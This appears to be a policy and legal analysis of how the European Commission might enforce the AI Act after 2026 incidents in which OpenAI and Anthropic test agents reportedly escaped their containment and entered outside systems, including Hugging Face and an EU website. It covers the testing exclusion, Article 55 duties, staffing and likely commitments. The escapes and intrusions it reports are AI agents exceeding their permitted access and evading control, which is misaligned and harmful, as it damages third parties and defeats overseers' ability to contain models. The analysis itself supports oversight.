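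Virkkunen described the safety questions in two speeches. On 9 October, she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

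According to her August interview with Euractiv, the Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AIs from stealing their models, including how they protect the buildings and machines that house them. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it.

These are sensible questions to begin with, because customers and journalists can hardly check such matters themselves. But the answers would describe company practice, so a company that had an agent escape the month before could still answer all of them convincingly if it had good procedures on paper.

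### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face.

In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on another incident, which affected a website in the EU. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently". According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models in her speech to the panel.

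In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. Some reports linked the requests to Virkkunen's Dublin speech, but she named no companies there, and the topics she listed match the August questions. The clearest confirmation came on 25 November in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office had asked both companies:

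- about every case in which a model had breached its containment;
- whether any of these cases had affected the EU;
- what they had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

The scientific panel contributed questions even though it had issued no publicly known qualified alert, which gives it more influence than the Act's formal procedure suggests. Its members had warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The request for every case addresses that concern. If a company leaves out an escape and a whistleblower later reports it, the Commission could pursue the incomplete answer as a separate breach.

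On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation in the everyday sense, but not yet in proceedings that could end in a fine. Opening such proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

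### The case that the Act does not cover testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious defence that the Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exclusion. Huxiu argues that these exclusions and the definition of a provider together leave an unreleased model outside Chapter V, however dangerous it is. On this view, the gap is built into the Act because the legislators had a finished product in mind.

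Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny, he also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company whose agent escapes has put it into service. The Act's definition supports him. Putting a system into service means supplying it for use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its agents to attack anyone.

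A separate exclusion in Article 2(6) helps the companies less, because it covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could rely on it for a model it never intends to sell, but a company testing a future product could not.

### The Commission's replies

The press has reported three versions of the Commission's position. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). An unnamed Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. In December, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure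 of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act does not mention escapes, although the official's version sounds reasonable. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition, which describes a planned trial.

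The Commission could also borrow from competition law. In *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission can act against conduct outside the EU if its effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission could use *Intel* to answer the objection that a test took place in America, but not the objection that the Act excludes tests. The official's version would also make compliance depend on luck. A company with poor containment would break the Act if its agent reached a server in Munich, but not if it reached one in Texas that no European used.

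The Act's text better supports Virkkunen's version. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it lists a model's "development" as a possible source of such risks, alongside its release and its use. If the duty covered only what happens after release, the word "development" would add little. Recital 115 refers to serious incidents that a model's development or use may cause, and Recital 114 calls for measures along the model's entire life cycle. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before a company has trained the model, so at least one duty under Chapter V applies before release.

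OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code's safety chapter, in which signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks during development too. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv headline. The Commission could ask why OpenAI would make that notification if the Act did not apply.

The companies can answer each point. Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition, and a model still in testing does not. "Development" may refer to work on a model after its release, or to dangers that arise in training and remain when customers get the model. A recital can't override an article, and a voluntary code can't extend a law. A company may also report an incident out of caution without accepting that it had to.

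Both sides can cite Recital 97, under which the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company would argue that a test is a purely internal process, while the Commission would argue that an agent inside another organisation's systems may well affect the rights of people whose data is stored there.

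### A narrower way through

The Commission probably does not need to win this argument in full. Much depends on what the company did with the model next.

Suppose an agent escapes during a test in June 2027, and the company releases the underlying model in September. By then the company must have assessed the model's systemic risks. If the company ignored the escape in its assessment, it has breached Article 55 on the day of release. The Commission can find that breach without applying the Act to the test itself, using the escape as evidence of a risk the company knew about.

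If the company were testing a new version of a model that Europeans already used, the Commission could say that the model was already on the market, because its guidelines treat later development as part of the same model's life. The company would argue that the new version was a different model, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Still, this is a better argument for the Commission than the comparison with a virus.

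The companies' defence is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company ever receives and that does not build on a released one. In that case, the exclusion and the definition both favour the company, and the Commission would probably lose because it would have to rely on recitals and the word "development" in Article 55.

The October requests fit the narrower approach. The AI Office can collect evidence about the models the companies sell today by asking what they have changed in their risk assessments since the incidents.

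### What a ruling would change

| | If the exclusion covers all testing before release | If the duties cover the whole life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Containing a model during tests | Outside the AI Act, but other laws still apply | Part of the duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity |
| A serious incident during a test | No duty to report it under Article 55 | The provider must report it |
| Access for the AI Office's evaluators | Only to models on the market | Also to models still in development |
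| A model the company keeps for itself | Mostly unsupervised | Possibly covered, depending on Recital 97 |
| A poor risk assessment at release | Breach | Breach |

A ruling for the companies would not make escapes lawful. Article 2(8) requires companies to follow other EU law in their research and testing, and national computer crime laws also apply. According to Bot Mutiny, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach under the state's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But such laws deal with damage after it happens and do not require a company to show an authority in advance how it contains its models.

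The legislators could close that gap. Huxiu reports that development can trigger the rules in an Illinois AI safety law, and that California counts the computation used to retrain a model when deciding which developers its law covers. Even there, according to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties depend on deployment.

A broad ruling for the Commission would also have drawbacks. Safety researchers often deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in models to learn how to prevent it. If every such experiment could lead to a report or a demand for access, companies might run fewer of them or record less about them. The AI Office would also have to monitor models through months of training, with a staff that already seems small for supervising released ones. A court could avoid many of these problems by holding that the duties cover containment during tests but not the experiments themselves, although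 Article 55 does not make that distinction.

A ruling is probably years away, because the question would most likely reach the General Court only through a decision ordering access to a model or imposing a fine.

### The problem of dates

The best-known incidents may also be too early to support a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them in July 2026, but Article 101, which provides for the fines, has applied only since 2 August. The duties in Article 55 already existed in July, but no fine was yet available for breaching them. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, so the Commission probably can't fine a company for a failure that began and ended in July.

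The Commission would need something that continued or happened later, such as a risk assessment that was still inadequate in the autumn, a new incident, or an incomplete answer to the October request. The incident on the European website may be more useful to the Commission. OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks, according to a report in The Next Web that Cornelißen cites. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

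Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. OpenAI could also argue that the incident was not serious under the Act, which requires consequences such as serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. If that is right, Article 55 did not require a report.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

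Sceptics who doubt that the Commission will do much more than send letters often point first to its staffing. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, an official told Soares that the unit had 38 staff.

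The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people. That would rise to 110 if the EU budget funds all 38 posts the Commission has requested and the AI Office assigns them all to models. Pour Demain recommends 160 for 2030, which is 50 more, even without allowing for the compliance team's other work. Answers are due from more than 30 companies, and the safety team has little more than one person for each.

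Chloé Touzet of SaferAI counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, so she told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The October requests follow her advice about which providers to concentrate on, but not her advice against waiting for a major incident.

The Commission also has help from outside the AI Office. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, Mätzler reports. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, which suggests that the Commission is preparing to use its power to evaluate models. These steps answer the narrower complaint that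 EU regulators can't understand the technology, but they don't replace the officials who have to draft a decision that will survive in court.

### What the Digital Services Act cases suggest

Under the DSA, the Commission has opened cases quickly and usually finished them slowly. It sent X a formal request for information in October 2023 and opened proceedings that December. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved at about the same pace. But it did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening the case, and that fine dealt with only part of the case. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, when the models in question will probably be obsolete.

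Cases end sooner when the company offers commitments. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok offered to withdraw the reward programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. The case against the online marketplace AliExpress took longer. The Commission opened it in March 2024 and accepted binding commitments on most of the issues in June 2025.

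The comparison with the DSA may make the AI Office look more capable than it is. Christoph notes that the officials who enforce the DSA could draw on years of experience with competition cases and on a larger staff. Their task was also easier in one respect, because nobody disputed that the DSA applied to a platform with millions of European users. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, will invoke the testing exclusion at every stage.

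### Pressure from the United States

Most companies with the most advanced models are American, and the US government has treated European fines on American technology companies as a trade dispute. After the fine on X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European companies, naming Mistral among others, and the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the country. In July 2026, Donald Trump made threats over the €890 million fine on Google.

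The Commission imposed both fines anyway, which is the best evidence that threats alone do not stop it. The pressure may still affect the amounts. Christoph puts 3% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, so the €890 million fine is less than 0.3% of turnover, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. But a low fine does not prove that the Commission was afraid, because it must also weigh how serious a breach is and how long it lasted.

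A case about escaped agents may also be politically easier than one about advertising or app stores. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the commission demanded documents about their safety incidents on the same day as Virkkunen's speech in Dublin. In June the US government temporarily blocked two of Anthropic's models. The US government would find it awkward to call European questions about the same incidents an attack on American industry, though it might still object to a fine.

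### Will the Commission go further?

The Commission tells sceptics that it has already started enforcing the Act. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Act was "fully enforced". According to Cornelißen, he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The threat was new, but it does not fit the incidents well, because the Commission can recall a model only if it is on the market, and the companies say that these agents escaped during tests.

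Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would invite the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). These talks need not replace enforcement, though sceptics may see them that way, since the Commission also kept talking to platforms while it investigated them under the DSA. SaferAI and others set a harder test in their letter before enforcement began, asking whether the Commission would use penalties "in appropriate circumstances". After four months it had imposed none, but the procedural regulation had been in force for less than that, and no careful authority could have investigated and fined a company in that time.

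Proceedings against at least one of the two companies seem likely, because the Commission has spoken about the incidents too often and too severely to close the matter quietly. A fine for the July escapes themselves seems unlikely because of the testing exclusion and the dates.

The first fine under Article 101 may instead come from the copyright-related obligations. If a company released a model after August 2025, published no training summary and ignored two formal requests, the Commission could bring a case without evaluators or arguments about testing. It would have to show only that the summary was missing and that the company was at least negligent, and the ignored requests would make negligence fairly easy to show. Such a fine would please authors and publishers, but it would be little evidence of whether the Commission is willing to act against a dangerous model.

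For OpenAI and Anthropic, binding commitments are more likely than a fine. Either company could offer stricter containment and prompt reports of any escape, and the Commission could make the containment measures binding within months, as it did with TikTok's promise. This would let the companies avoid a finding against them and the Commission avoid a judgment that might confirm the testing exclusion. But no court would have ruled on the companies' objection, so the next company whose agent escaped could raise it again.
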